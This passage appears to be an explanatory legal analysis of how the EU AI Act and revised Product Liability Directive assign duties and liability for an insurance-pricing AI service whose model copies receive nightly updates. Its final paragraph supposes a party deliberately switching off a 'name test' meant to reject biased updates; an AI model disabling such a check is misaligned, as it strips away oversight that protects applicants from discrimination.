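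Under the AI Act, the service is the provider of this high-risk system and the insurer is its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The developer must agree in writing to give the service the information and technical help it needs to comply. If the service sold only a general assistant and the insurer decided to price policies with it, the insurer would become the provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the service would then have to share its documentation and known failure modes with the insurer, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the service might not find out until someone complained.

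These roles determine who owes duties to regulators, not who pays the applicant, and the European Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose models don't apply to liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including software that keeps learning, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or an inflated price alone. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the service under their contract. If a copy's advice had injured someone, the directive would be more relevant, and the service would struggle to argue that the fault arose after the sale, because it controls the nightly updates.

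If the copy had trained on the agent's own computer, the service might never have held the weights or been able to test them. Making the agent liable may achieve little because, as Wilf-Townsend notes, some users are hard to catch or can't afford to pay. The service should still answer for the training program it supplied, including whether that program ran the name test and rejected updates that failed. If the agent had deliberately switched the test off, the agent would bear much more of the responsibility.
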